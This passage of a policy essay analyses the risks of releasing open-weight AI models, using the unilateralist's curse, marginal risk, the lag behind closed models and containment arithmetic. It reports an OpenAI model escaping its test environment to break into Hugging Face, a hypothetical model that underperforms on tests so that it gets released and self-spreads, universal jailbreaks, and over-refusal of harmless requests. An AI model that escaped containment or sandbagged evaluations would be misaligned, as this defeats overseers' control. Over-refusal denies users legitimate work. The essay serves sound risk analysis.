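One developer's unfiltered or less careful release can undo the benefit of another's filtering, careful testing, wide safety margin or decision not to publish. This is why the least cautious developer has so much influence under the fourth premise of the argument about release.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia for hunting. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg use the story to illustrate a problem that arises whenever any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. Even if they all want what is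 best for everyone, they will estimate the consequences differently, and it takes only one favourable estimate for someone to act. The person who acts therefore tends to be the one who most underestimates the harm.

Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, that n developers could publish it, and that each has a probability p of wrongly concluding that it should. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them publishes is

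1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1 and n = 10, the probability that at least one developer releases the model is about 65%, even though each judges correctly nine times out of ten.

| Chance that each developer misjudges the release | 3 developers | 10 developers | 30 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% |

Better judgment can make up for a larger number of developers. Ten developers who each err 1% of the time are less likely to release the model than three who each err 5% of the time.

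This can happen even if nobody is reckless or optimistic. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error, which is as likely to be too low as too high. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of estimating a positive value. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is about 50%. As the group grows, the average estimate gets more accurate, but the highest estimate, which decides the outcome, gets further from the true value.

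Real developers also have commercial reasons to publish, which the model leaves out. Suppose five companies are each considering the same harmful release, and the business it would bring makes each company value it half a standard deviation more highly. Each company's chance of publishing rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one publishes rises from 58% to 84%.

Developers also differ in how careful they are. If nine of ten developers each have a 2% chance of publishing a harmful model and the tenth has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one does so is about 58%. Even if the nine never made a mistake, it would still be 50%. The outcome here depends mostly on the least cautious developer, whereas in the first example any of the ten might have been the one to publish.

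### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

AI developers don't judge independently, because they read the same research and often run the same tests. In a footnote to an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledge that people in real cases probably have overlapping information, and that allowing for this would require a far more complex model.

A crude calculation shows the direction of the effect. Suppose the ten developers share one judgment in half of all cases, so that they are all right or all wrong, and judge independently in the other half. With p = 0.1, the chance of a harmful release falls from 65% to about 38%. If they always shared one judgment, it would be 10%, however many developers there were.

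This is less reassuring than it sounds, because shared evidence can mislead every developer at once. No developer can test its model with training methods that don't exist yet. If this gap led all ten to misjudge a release together 40% of the time, the chance of a harmful release would still be 40%, and no developer would dissent and warn the others. The cause would be the tests (premise 3), not the number of developers (premise 4), so restraining the least cautious one would not reduce the risk.

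Correlation also affects how much developers can learn from one another. A company has strong reason to doubt its own optimism if nine others have independently decided to hold back similar models, but much less if all nine relied on the same flawed test.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which says that people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They describe several ways to do this.

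One option is to share data and reasoning before anybody decides. This might settle many disagreements between AI developers, but a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon could itself be dangerous to circulate.

Each developer could also raise its own standard for release. Its decision to publish changes the outcome only if all the others hold back, so it should judge the release on the assumption that everyone else has found it harmful. In one version of the model, two people should each act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation. Bostrom and colleagues concede that people can seldom do such calculations in practice.

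The remaining approach is to follow a group decision while still disagreeing with it, which their slogan describes as "comply in action, defy in thought". The decision might come from a law or from a majority vote among those able to act. In theory, voting greatly reduces the risk of a mistaken release. If ten developers each had a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful release as safe, and publishing required six votes, the chance of approval would be about 1 in 7,000. Nearly all of this improvement depends on the developers making independent errors, because if all ten shared a single judgment, the chance would be 10%.

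Scientists have jointly paused research over safety concerns before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

AI developers would find it harder to copy this kind of vote. A vote limited to companies that can build such a model would exclude people who never tried because they thought it too dangerous, and everyone else the release affects. Some companies might also vote and then ignore the result. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a country that plans to do this, and suggest that the others might reasonably refuse to let it vote.

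They also point out that national laws can recreate the curse among countries. If each country decides for itself, the one with the most favourable view of the step will allow it. This applies to open weights because people anywhere can download a model once one government has allowed a company to publish it.

### How much developers differed in 2026

Z.AI released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

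SaferAI, a safety non-profit, then tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. Z.AI had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer TechCrunch's questions.

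This result is better evidence of how Z.AI prepared the release than of how dangerous the weights are, because people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, as CAISI also notes. Closed developers aren't necessarily careful either. The Next Web also reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

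Two months later Z.AI was more cautious. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills. Z.AI later co-wrote the risk framework with Concordia AI. The least cautious developer can therefore change over time, so a ranking from June may be wrong by August.

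Reflection, a newcomer, took more visible precautions with Beam, its first open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and hacking, and includes tests by the outside companies Gray Swan and Irregular. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but it also fails to comply with 18.5% of harmless ones, which could give even well-meaning users a reason to strip out its safety training.

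Other developers are harder to compare because they publish different kinds of information:

- OpenAI has named danger levels, such as "High" in biology, and trained gpt-oss to be as harmful as possible before publishing it.
- Meta has an Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite it as a case of a developer admitting that methods for monitoring released models are still underdeveloped.
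- Mistral has published Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images. It protects only people who choose to run it.
- DeepSeek put its R1 paper through peer review at the journal *Nature*, which gave outside scientists a chance to question its claims.
- Moonshot helped to prepare public software for Kimi K3's release day, which made the model easier to use.

The last three are facts about how companies support or document a release. Outsiders can't learn from them how dangerous a model would have to be before Mistral, DeepSeek or Moonshot withheld it, and without knowing that, nobody can sensibly estimate p for these companies.

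### Marginal risk

A developer can reply that its own release makes no difference. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. By that standard, a release does no harm if it adds nothing to what people can already get. If thousands of people have copies of an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives its users of whatever it does better.

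OpenAI and Thinking Machines both reasoned this way. OpenAI compared its hostile version of gpt-oss with three open-weight models and with its closed model o3. Thinking Machines says Inkling and Inkling-Small were not the most capable models at the frontier, so it mainly asked whether releasing their weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It concluded that this probably wouldn't, because people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous fields and defenders were already dealing with them. It also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or its ease of customisation, would make a harmful ability easier to use, which could help more people do harm even if the model only matched earlier ones on every test.

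A developer's estimate of marginal risk depends on what it compares the model with. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends comparing an open-weight model with existing tools and closed models. But an attacker who uses a closed model has to get past its safeguards and may lose the account. Publishing weights that match a closed model's abilities removes both obstacles, so the marginal risk isn't zero. The comparison with other open-weight models is therefore stronger evidence in gpt-oss's favour than the comparison with o3.

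Two models with the same scores on release day may not stay equal, since larger models often gain more from later training and scaffolding. If a very large model ties with a much smaller one that is already public, releasing it may add nothing at first but a good deal two years later. A developer therefore needs to compare how capable both models could become, but according to premise 3, nobody can reliably make that kind of forecast.

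### The rising baseline

The reasoning about marginal risk is sound when a release adds no risk but less reliable when it adds a little, and tests often can't distinguish the two cases.

Suppose the best published model scores 60 on the arbitrary scale used earlier, the danger threshold is 100, and tests can't reliably detect differences smaller than 3 points. One developer after another publishes a model 2 points better than the last, and each truthfully reports no clear difference from the previous one. After 20 releases, the public has a model that scores 100. Comparing its model with the previous one would not have given any developer, including the twentieth, a reason to stop.

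When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it accepted that the model might add slightly to the biological capability of open models. When Thinking Machines assessed Inkling in 2026, gpt-oss was already one of the existing open-weight models, so any capability it had added no longer counted as new. Neither company's tests suggest that these two releases pushed publicly available capability past a biological danger threshold, but the case illustrates how a risk that one developer accepts becomes part of the next developer's baseline.

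A careless developer can raise the baseline much faster. Once GLM-5.2 was public, a cautious company could publish any model that was no more dangerous and reasonably claim that it had added no risk. Careful developers can't stop such a release by holding back their own models, and afterwards they have a good reason to release comparable ones.

Concordia AI and Z.AI acknowledge that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even when each looks acceptable. They want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. They also use "red lines", fixed limits beyond which a developer should suspend a release regardless of what else is available. A red line would stop the series in the example if someone knew where it was and every developer respected it.

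Another part of their framework makes the problem worse. It calls for the strictest review when an open-weight model is more capable than the best closed ones, and only simplified evaluation when it is well below them. As closed models improve, a model with a given level of capability can end up needing only the simplified evaluation, even if defences have stayed the same. This could happen quickly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in hacking, leading open-weight models perform like closed ones from four to seven months earlier.

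Small steps also give defenders a chance to study each new model while it is only slightly more dangerous than the last. If defenders keep up, the threshold rises along with the baseline. Twenty steps of 2 points spread over several years would give them far more time than one jump of 40 to the same final level of capability.

The US government once built such a baseline into a regulation. In January 2025 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued a rule on exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The rule exempted all published weights because the bureau judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The bureau reasoned that anyone who wanted to use AI to threaten national security would not need a weaker closed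 model when a stronger open one was free.

That is sensible, but it let whoever published the strongest model determine how much the US government controlled. The exemption made little difference at first, since even Llama 3.1 405B had taken only about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. But if a company anywhere had published a model well above the limit, every weaker closed model would have escaped the controls. On 13 May 2025 the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, so nobody found out how the exemption would have worked over several years.

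### How many developers can decide

Only a few companies can train a model near the frontier. Reflection used 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips over four weeks for Beam's reinforcement learning. If all of them ran throughout, they used about 7 million chip-hours. Even at $2 an hour, the rate Hyperstack charged for the much older H100, that would cost about $14 million, not including the original training. If p = 0.1, reducing the number of capable developers from ten to three lowers the chance of a harmful release from 65% to 27%.

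But the group can grow quickly. Reflection had never published a model's weights before Beam, which it describes as competitive with GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model only months earlier. More companies can also reach a given level of capability as training gets cheaper, so n may be 3 this year and 30 a few years later for the same capability.

Restraint is also more valuable than premise 4 suggests, because there are few developers and they become able to build a given kind of model at different times. Let b be the month in which a developer can first build the model and w the number of months it then waits before publishing. The public gets the model in the month given by the smallest b + w among all developers.

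| Developer | Can build the model in month | Waits | Would publish in month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 24 months | 24 |
| B | 6 | 12 months | 18 |
| C | 9 | not at all | 9 |

C decides the release date, but A's restraint still delayed it from month 0 to month 9. If defenders need six months to prepare, that delay may prevent the catastrophe. If C needed 30 months to build the model, B would decide the date, although C would still be the least cautious. In the earlier example of five developers, the restraint of four achieved very little because the fifth could publish just as early.

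Developers also watch one another. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman published a warning about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art. Z.AI still released the weights after its two weeks of testing with vetted security partners. Watching rivals can also encourage a release, because a company that expects a rival to publish an equivalent model soon will have less reason to hold back its own.

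Governments have more power. The order that led Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5 took effect within hours, although for open weights a government would have to act before publication. So far governments have mostly chosen not to do so. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models doesn't appear to cover open ones. In the same article, Graham Webster of Stanford notes that China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. Still, most of the companies that publish leading open-weight models are American or Chinese, so if both governments required approval before a dangerous release, very few developers could still act alone. Premise 4 therefore describes current policy, which these two governments could largely change.

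### When a cautious developer is wrong

A developer may also withhold a model that would have done more good than harm. If ten companies can build equivalent models and publish them freely, this rarely deprives the public for long, because only one of them has to judge correctly. But if only one company can build the model, its mistake keeps the model from everyone.

Requiring unanimous approval to stop the least cautious developer creates the same kind of problem, because it in effect lets the most cautious one decide. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" and give the veto in the UN Security Council as an example. Suppose that ten developers must all agree to a beneficial release and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The formula again gives about 65%, this time for the chance that the group blocks the release.

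A release can have substantial benefits. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Each may be right about a different kind of defender. A technology company with its own security engineers can use a new open-weight model almost immediately, while a hospital may have to wait for someone to sell it a product.

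History offers some support for acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is not at all clear that following their principle would have led to better outcomes in the past. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this admission as a major weakness in their case. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier generations deferred too much to authority, so a bias towards acting alone may have helped to offset that deference.

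Open-weight releases have a good record too, but Ellsberg's leak and past model releases had a limited worst case. A developer can later release a model it wrongly withheld but can't recall one it wrongly published, and this difference matters more when the possible harm is much larger. Suppose a model would bring 1 unit of benefit a month but might cause 1,000 units of harm, and a year's wait would reveal whether it is dangerous. Waiting gives up 12 units of benefit. If the chance of harm is 2%, waiting avoids 20 units of expected harm and is worthwhile. At 1%, it avoids only 10 units, and the developer should publish. If another company will publish an equivalent model next month anyway, the first developer's wait prevents very little harm in either case.

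## Whether open or closed systems reach the critical point first

The main objection to the argument about release is that the most capable AI systems are closed. If AI above some level of capability could disempower humanity, a closed developer will probably reach that level months before anyone can download a comparable model. The first critical try would then happen inside that company, and open-weight models would catch up only after the outcome was clear.

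Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made a version of this objection in August 2026. He puts the closed developers' lead at about six months and expects it to last. He says nobody currently knows how to align AI, so the big companies don't have control of the danger, and hobbyists with open-weight models can't take that control away. If the companies do learn to align their systems, those systems will have six months to warn people about dangerous open models, prepare for them and plan a response. He expects defenders to have the advantage over attackers even after that. On this argument, open weights add only a limited risk of takeover in either case.

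Alexander doesn't discuss the intermediate case where a closed developer can't align its system but can contain it. Nobody could safely rely on that system's warnings, but it wouldn't have taken over. Whether an open-weight model then gets the first chance to take over depends on how long the developer can contain its system and how far behind the open models are.

### The open-weight lag

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that open-weight models lagged the best models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. They compared models on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, they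 recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

That test is lenient. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). But its margin of error, from 148 to 159, includes the scores of several newer closed models. If the open model's own score has to be higher, the average lag grows to six months. The average gap of 8 points also suggests a lag of more than four months, because it is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

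Edwards and Emberson give two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models, which then have no public score. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month gap into one of nearly eight months. It also cautions that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve them badly.

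In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it tested, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. One attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

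AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or lack of persistence. The networks also have no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. A bigger limitation is that the closed models GLM-5.2 matched date from February or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. CAISI, the American testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

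In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's hacking index and found a somewhat longer lag than AISI had. Lyptus Research had earlier estimated a 5.7-month lag in hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a shorter lag in general ability in December. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. The lag is always shortest on the day of a new release, so figures from release days make open models look closer than averages like Epoch AI's do.

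| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Many benchmarks, average over five months | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best open model | 3 months |
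| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best American open model | 6 months |

The lag may also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in November that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, could fall up to nine months behind. The US government had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and American developers had made it harder to train other models on their models' answers. Nine months is a forecast, though, and Moonshot had just published a model only two months behind.

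Alexander's six-month figure is within the range of these measurements, though a little high for general ability. None of them covers the ability to help with biological weapons or to take over, so the lag in those abilities, which matters most, could be quite different.

### When an open release would come first

Suppose that a closed developer builds a system capable of taking over and contains it for h months, meaning that for this long it gives the system no real chance to try. Let L be the open-weight lag at that level of capability (earlier, L stood for the time that defences take to build). An open model that can do the same appears L months after the closed one, so an open release is the first critical try only if

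h > L

If the open model lags by 6 months, a developer that contains its system for 2 months makes the first critical try, 4 months before the open model appears. If the developer contains its system for 9 months, the open release comes first, by 3 months.

Both periods begin when the developer first has the system, which can be well before launch. Raschka notes that companies' private models may have reached the scores he compares at an earlier date. If a company works on a system internally for 3 months and open models trail its launch by 6 months, L is 9 months. L would also be longer if a takeover needed thousands of copies running at once, because few people who download the weights could afford to run that many.

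The value of h depends on every closed developer near the frontier. Suppose company A contains its system for 12 months, while company B reaches the same level 2 months after A and contains its own for just 1 month. The first critical try then happens in month 3, even if A is still containing its system. As in the unilateralist's curse, the least careful company determines the timing. With a lag of 6 months, an open release comes first only if every closed developer that has reached the threshold by month 6 is still containing its system. A single careless closed developer is enough to make the objection true, so it is hard to refute.

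### Pauses and later improvements

If all the closed developers pause, they give open models time to catch up. Suppose they stop building more capable systems for x months while open-weight developers continue at their usual pace. The closed systems reach the threshold x months late, and the open ones reach it on time. An open release then comes first if

x + h > L

If open models lag closed ones by 6 months and containment lasts 3 months, then without a pause the first critical try happens at a closed developer in month 3. If closed developers pause for 4 months, their first critical try moves to month 7, but an open model reaches the threshold first, in month 6. The pause still gives everyone 3 more months. A longer pause would add no more time unless open-weight developers paused too.

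Open developers might slow down even if they didn't want to. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distilling stronger models, although several of the leading ones deny it. Outsiders can't distil a model that a company doesn't offer to the public. If the belief is correct, closed developers that stop releasing better models also slow down their open competitors, and L grows during the pause. If the denials are correct, L stays about the same.

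Improvements to a model after its release don't by themselves put open models ahead. When someone publishes a scaffold that adds 10 points to an open-weight model's score, closed developers can use it on their own stronger models, and the gap stays the same. Alexander goes further, saying that people can use today's open-weight models but not improve on them. This worries him less than a world where anyone with the weights could do the work of a frontier laboratory. The cheap training of s1 shows that his claim is too strong, but hardly anyone who downloads a model could improve it fast enough to keep up with the leading companies.

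A large improvement can still shorten L, the time between the two crossings. Suppose the threshold is 100, the best closed model is at 90, the best open one is at 82, and both rise by 2 points a month. The closed model crosses in 5 months and the open one in 9, so L is 4 months. If someone then publishes a method that adds 20 points to either model, both cross as soon as people apply it. The gap is still 8 points, but L has fallen from 4 months to perhaps a few weeks. If the closed developer contained its system for even 2 months, someone with a downloaded model would make the first critical try.

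More computing power per task can have a similar effect. The Decoder reports that in the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% success rate on hacking tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours when it had a budget of 2 million tokens. With 10 million, it had the same success rate on tasks that take experts 10.5 hours. Since 2024 the length of such tasks has doubled every 5.7 months, so the fivefold increase in tokens matched about 10 months of progress. If open models benefit as much, a rich user could make one outperform a closed model that runs on an ordinary token budget. The closed developer could raise its budget too, but it may have chosen not to for safety reasons.

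### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), an OpenAI model found new vulnerabilities by itself, escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live network. The consultancy sells cybersecurity services, so it has a reason to make such events sound dramatic, but even the basic facts count against the assumption that an unreleased system is contained.

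OpenAI didn't have to launch a product for this to happen. If a system capable of taking over had escaped in the same way, h would have been close to zero, and the open-weight lag would have made no difference. The incident therefore supports the view that the first critical try will happen at a closed developer.

It is only one incident, though, and it was not a critical try, since Hugging Face survived and everyone could learn from the failure. Hacking tests are also a hard case for containment, because the developer is asking the model to break into things. OpenAI and its competitors may now isolate their tests better, which would increase h. But developers need to contain a far more capable system than this one for months, and they haven't yet shown they can.

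The incident also gave supporters of open weights a good example. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM for its defence only after the guardrails of closed frontier models had blocked its requests, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Closed developers could solve this problem without publishing weights by giving trusted defenders access to versions with looser guardrails, but Hugging Face needed help that week.

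### How openness might lower the risk of a takeover

Even if a closed system makes the first critical try, earlier open-weight releases matter because they affect how well prepared people are. This point is central to Ryan Greenblatt's argument in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released*. He wrote the post in 2025, just after Anthropic had said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. He asks whether publishing the weights of a model that can give such help would be bad.

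His estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year assumes that otherwise only well-guarded closed models would have this ability. He values each death at $1 million to $10 million, which includes the wider economic damage of pandemics, so the annual cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubts that publishing the weights, rather than offering the same model through an interface, has ordinary benefits that large. In his view, only the effect on bigger later dangers, above all a takeover, can justify such a release.

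Those dangers dominate his calculation because he estimates that they are so large. He expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people on average, or about 1.6 billion out of 8 billion. If a year of open releases reduced that figure by one part in 10,000, it would save 160,000 lives in expectation, more than the 100,000 lost because of the releases. But if the releases increased the figure by one part in 10,000, they would more than double the harm. His conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on whether openness makes a takeover more or less likely, and hardly at all on the estimate of bioterrorism deaths.

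Greenblatt thinks releasing open weights probably makes a takeover less likely. Open weights make the public more aware of AI, and they let outside safety researchers do things an interface doesn't allow, such as fine-tuning a model however they like, studying a version that never refuses, and examining its internals. AISI says some of its research on model transparency requires access to weights. Greenblatt answered the objection that safety researchers mostly use small models by saying that they also use a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and will probably move to somewhat larger ones. He concedes that further releases may not matter. The benefit would also be much smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

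Outside researchers can use open weights to make AI more capable as well as safer, which Greenblatt considers probably bad on balance. A release can also reveal advances in training methods. One reader pointed out that North Korea probably can't build a frontier model from scratch but might be able to fine-tune one. More speculatively, Greenblatt suggests that open models could slow AI progress by reducing the biggest companies' profits, and so their investment.

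He doesn't campaign for such releases, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and he would consider it a unilateral and aggressive act for a company to publish a model like this. But he also advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against the release, because it probably helps them and they would lose political support by fighting it. A system capable of taking over would probably be past the point where he turns against open release, since it could speed up AI research or copy itself. His support for openness therefore ends at about the point where h and L begin to matter.

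Concordia AI and Z.AI left loss of control out of their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* because they found no substantial evidence that openness makes it worse, but Z.AI publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in that judgment. Evidence would also be scarce if the danger were real, because it would appear only when an open model came close to being able to take over. The framework still adopts red lines for loss of control from an earlier framework, and it warns that a flaw in one widely used base model can cause many applications to fail together, which resembles Carlsmith's worry about copies that fail without communicating.

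### Small incidents as early warnings

Open-weight models may also reveal dangers early. Thousands of people use a published model in ways its developer would never test, and some of them mean harm. If the model can do something dangerous, the first sign may be a small crime, and a government can react before anyone has a more capable version. By contrast, a closed developer may be the only one that knows what its best system can do.

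Alexander bases his political advice on this. He thinks societies hate to prepare for a threat but are eager to react once it has done some damage, and he cites 9/11, Covid-19 and the Hugging Face incident. He advises people worried about AI to save their influence for dangers where the first small disaster would come too late for society to react. He puts takeover in this group but not hacking. If criminals use open weights to cause billions of dollars in damage, he expects everyone to panic and ban them.

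Warnings of this kind came in autumn 2026. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, it turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. The same month, so many critical vulnerabilities were disclosed that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He notes that emergency responders were strained, but takes this as a sign that the system is working.

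So far, these warnings haven't led to a ban. Raschka lists two major open-weight releases after Black October, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November and Amazon's Ergo on 1 December. This is only a weak test of Alexander's prediction, because a few weeks is very little time for a government to act and people may have used closed models to find many of the vulnerabilities. But it is a little worrying for anyone who counts on a quick reaction to the first damage.

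Alexander recognises that an early warning doesn't help against a system that hides its aims. Crimes committed with a model show what it can do for a criminal but not what it would do on its own behalf. In a scenario described by a reader of Greenblatt's post, a dangerous model deliberately does badly on its developer's internal tests, the developer publishes its weights in the belief that it is harmless, and copies start spreading by themselves. The open-weight lag, L, protects people from this only if the developer is behind the frontier, because L would be zero if the world's most capable developer published its weights.

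Early attacks would also give too little warning if harm jumped from minor to catastrophic. Alexander thinks such a jump is unlikely for biological weapons because most bioterrorists are incompetent. The median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero, and classic agents such as anthrax and ricin don't scale up to mass killing. He also argues that AI will probably make attacks more frequent at the same time as it makes them deadlier, so small attacks should come first. This is his reply to the worry that nobody may attempt an attack while AI is only slightly helpful.

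This is more convincing for anthrax than for a contagious virus. Anthrax kills few people beyond those the attacker exposes, so a beginner's attack is likely to be small. A contagious virus can turn one modest success into a pandemic. Most of the deaths in Greenblatt's estimate come from rare events of this kind, which may not be preceded by smaller ones. He also fears that a well-publicised first attack could inspire others, as mass shootings do in the United States, in which case the warning itself would add to the danger.

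### Different answers for misuse and takeover

The objection that closed systems come first is weak when the danger is misuse. A closed developer whose model could help a terrorist can still block requests and close accounts, so reaching the threshold first doesn't cause a catastrophe. The danger becomes much greater when people can use the same ability without those controls. That happens when somebody publishes comparable weights, unless thieves or jailbreakers get around the controls earlier. The closed developers' lead of four to seven months, which AISI calls preparation time, may be enough to find and repair many flaws in important software. It is far too short to build biological defences if these take years, as Amodei argues. In that case, the decision to release the weights can still be the last chance to prevent a catastrophe, even though closed models had the ability first.

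The objection is much stronger for takeover. Given what happened at OpenAI, at least one closed developer would probably fail to contain such a system for six months, so open-weight models would come too late to make the first critical try. But this depends on closed developers being careless. If they all learned to contain their systems for two years, or a treaty forced them to, while open-weight developers stayed six months behind, an open model capable of taking over would be available for download 18 months before the containment ended.

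## Rules and release practices that respond to the argument

Most proposals for dealing with open-weight models target one premise of the argument. Developers can take reversible steps before the irreversible step of releasing the weights, regulators can require tests, and governments can try to limit who can build a dangerous model. Other proposals try to raise the capability level at which a model becomes dangerous, without changing or restricting the models themselves.

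### Releasing a model in stages

Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the best-known attempt to reduce the risk of publishing weights that can't be recalled. The company describes the process in its *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI opened access more widely and through an API. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

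SiliconANGLE reported that subscribers to Z.AI's coding service could already use GLM-5.3 while the company was still holding back the weights. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.AI kept the sensitive exploit features for its partners and added safeguards against malicious requests. The partners therefore probably had early access to those features at about the same time that paying customers had the rest of the model.

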